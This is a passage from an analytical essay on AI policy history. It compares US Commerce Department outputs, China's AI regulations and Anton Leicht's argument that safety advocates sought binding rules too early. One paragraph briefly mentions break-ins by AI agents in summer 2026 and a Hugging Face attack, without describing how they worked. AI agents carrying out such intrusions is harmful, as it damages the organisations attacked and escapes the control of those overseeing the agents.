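Another approach is to compare two topics that the same government dealt with at the same time. Biden's executive order contains a good pair, because it gave the Commerce Department the same deadline for writing a generative AI companion to NIST's framework and for studying openly released models. The companion could build on the existing framework, but researchers had never agreed on a rule for open models.

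The department produced detailed guidance on generative AI, but on open models it mainly asked for more evidence. The president, the department and the deadline were the same in both cases, so none of them can explain the difference.

Preparation is a plausible explanation, but there are at least two others. The order asked for guidance in one case and for a report with recommendations in the other, so the results were bound to look different. Open models were also far more controversial, and the difficulty of the subject may explain both why researchers hadn't prepared a rule and why officials hesitated. Waiting for evidence may also have been the right decision, in which case a finished rule would only have made it easier to act too soon.

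Gisselquist points out in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that researchers have little clear guidance on choosing such pairs, and that the literature tends to assume they can choose from a known set of cases. Here they can't, because there is no complete list of AI policy topics from 2022. This pair therefore illustrates how preparation might help, but someone who looked hard enough could probably find a pair that suggests the opposite. Ten or twenty pairs, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, would be much better evidence.

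### China

China can serve as a comparison case because the AI safety field had little input there. According to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023), the government issued its rules on recommendation algorithms on 31 December 2021, and they took effect in March 2022. It issued the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, and they took effect in January 2023.

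Both sets of rules were first meant to control information. The Communist Party worried that news apps were choosing stories by algorithm, and that deepfakes could spread false ones. Academics, journalists and companies later added other concerns, such as unfair prices and workers' rights. Sheehan traces many provisions to Chinese scholars and think tanks, and found no sign that President Xi had directed the details.

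On paper, China was better prepared for ChatGPT than any Western government because it already had a binding rule that covered most kinds of generative AI, including text. But the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that had drafted the rule, quickly judged it inadequate. The regulator had been thinking mainly about deepfakes. A visible label makes sense for those, but it does little about false or forbidden statements in a chatbot's answers. The rule also applied only to services provided over the internet.

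The regulator published draft rules on 11 April 2023, 132 days after ChatGPT came out. It could work quickly because it reused much of the earlier regulation, including a registry in which companies describe their algorithms and the data used to train them. The draft required training data and answers to be "true and accurate", which no chatbot could guarantee. After a public debate among companies and scholars, the government issued a much less restrictive version.

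China's experience is strong evidence that a government can regulate AI without help from the AI safety field. But China had groundwork of its own, so its experience doesn't show that preparation is useless. The registry saved time in 2023, much as NIST's framework did in the United States. The deep synthesis rule shows that even groundwork that is finished, official and binding can fail to fit the product that causes the surge.

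The comparison also suggests that local groundwork influences the content of new rules. ChatGPT prompted new rules in China, Europe and the United States. China's rules extended earlier controls on online content, while the Western rules included tests of whether a model could help with weapons or lead to a loss of human control. The AI safety field is one likely reason for that difference, but there are many others, including China's one-party rule, its strict censorship and a regulator whose main job was to control what people could read.

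China was also exposed to foreign ideas. Sheehan describes Chinese scholars and companies studying American debates, including New York City's rules on algorithmic transparency. A true comparison would need a country with no exposure to ideas from abroad, and no country with an advanced AI industry is that isolated.

Democracies would be more comparable with one another, but their contact with the field wasn't random either. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, credits the British institute and the Bletchley summit to Rishi Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates. That may be right, but Sunak chose to keep meeting them. A prime minister less interested in the subject would have had fewer meetings, and might have done less even after the same number of meetings.

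### Whether the field asked for binding rules too early

In December 2024, Anton Leicht, then a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, drew a different lesson from the same events. He argued that advocates should have used the first surge to build institutions such as the British testing institute, and held back most of their demands for binding rules until the dangers were easier to see.

Leicht argues that a safety law gives companies paperwork immediately but prevents harms that may be years away, so nobody's life visibly improves. To win support anyway, advocates have to describe frightening possibilities. Even if they do so carefully, politicians tend to remember the worst scenario. If that scenario does not happen soon, politicians trust the next warning less. Leicht thinks this happened with biological weapons, where some decision-makers felt more urgency than the evidence at the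 time justified.

He also thinks early campaigns create organised opponents. The companies and academics who fought California's SB 1047 knew each other afterwards and had their arguments ready. But a new institute threatens hardly anyone. It can hire experts and gain the trust of officials, and its advice will carry weight when a danger becomes obvious.

In his later essay, written after the February 2025 Paris summit, Leicht argued that the 2023 approach would not work again. In 2023, he wrote, politicians knew they did not understand AI, so they welcomed experts who could explain it, and those experts could add their own warnings. By 2025 politicians thought they understood it, and an aide could find out in minutes which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. He advised against another fight like that one in California.

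The best reply is that laws take years to make and enforce. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. After the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, European officials could therefore demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks. A government that started only after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 and took as long as the EU could not fine anyone until late 2031. *Radical Optionality* describes the same dilemma more generally: governments risk making bad rules if they act early, but may lose the chance to govern the technology if they wait.

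Leicht can answer that the Act also illustrates his worry about regulating things that do not yet exist, since it is unclear whether the Act covers incidents that began in tests. Governments can also act faster than the EU did. Biden signed his executive order eleven months after ChatGPT's release, though his successor revoked it just as quickly.

California's second attempt at an AI safety law is harder for Leicht to explain. The expert report that followed the veto of SB 1047 led Senator Wiener to change SB 53 before it passed, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Leicht had expected SB 1047's opponents to be more effective the next time, but Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that companies were less vocal about the new bill, though they still worked against it quietly.

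Companies had less to oppose in SB 53, and a modest bill might have passed in 2024 if nobody had tried the stronger one first. Still, the stronger bill's defeat did not keep SB 53 from becoming law.

Supporters of early rules also argue that institutions need laws to grow. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called this a chicken-and-egg problem in testimony to Canadian members of parliament (openparliament.ca). He said nobody builds a large system for testing and certifying AI models if no rule creates customers for it. Britain is a partial counterexample, because its institute became one of the world's leading testers with public money and voluntary access to models. Aguirre's argument applies better to private auditors, who need paying customers.

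Institutions also proved less secure than they looked in December 2024. The American institute survived the change of president, but with a new name, a narrower mission and several changes of director. Leicht had anticipated part of this because he thought the institute's link to Biden's contested order made it vulnerable. The British institute had no such link, and Leicht noted that the Labour government elected in 2024 had mostly kept its Conservative predecessor's commitments on safety. But Britain later also narrowed its institute's work to security.

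Nobody can observe what would have happened if the field had built institutions and waited to ask for laws, as Leicht would have preferred. Britain came closest, and its institute is the most successful of its kind. But the institute needs companies' permission to test their models, and the British case cannot show whether those companies would have cooperated as much if no other government had been threatening them with binding rules.
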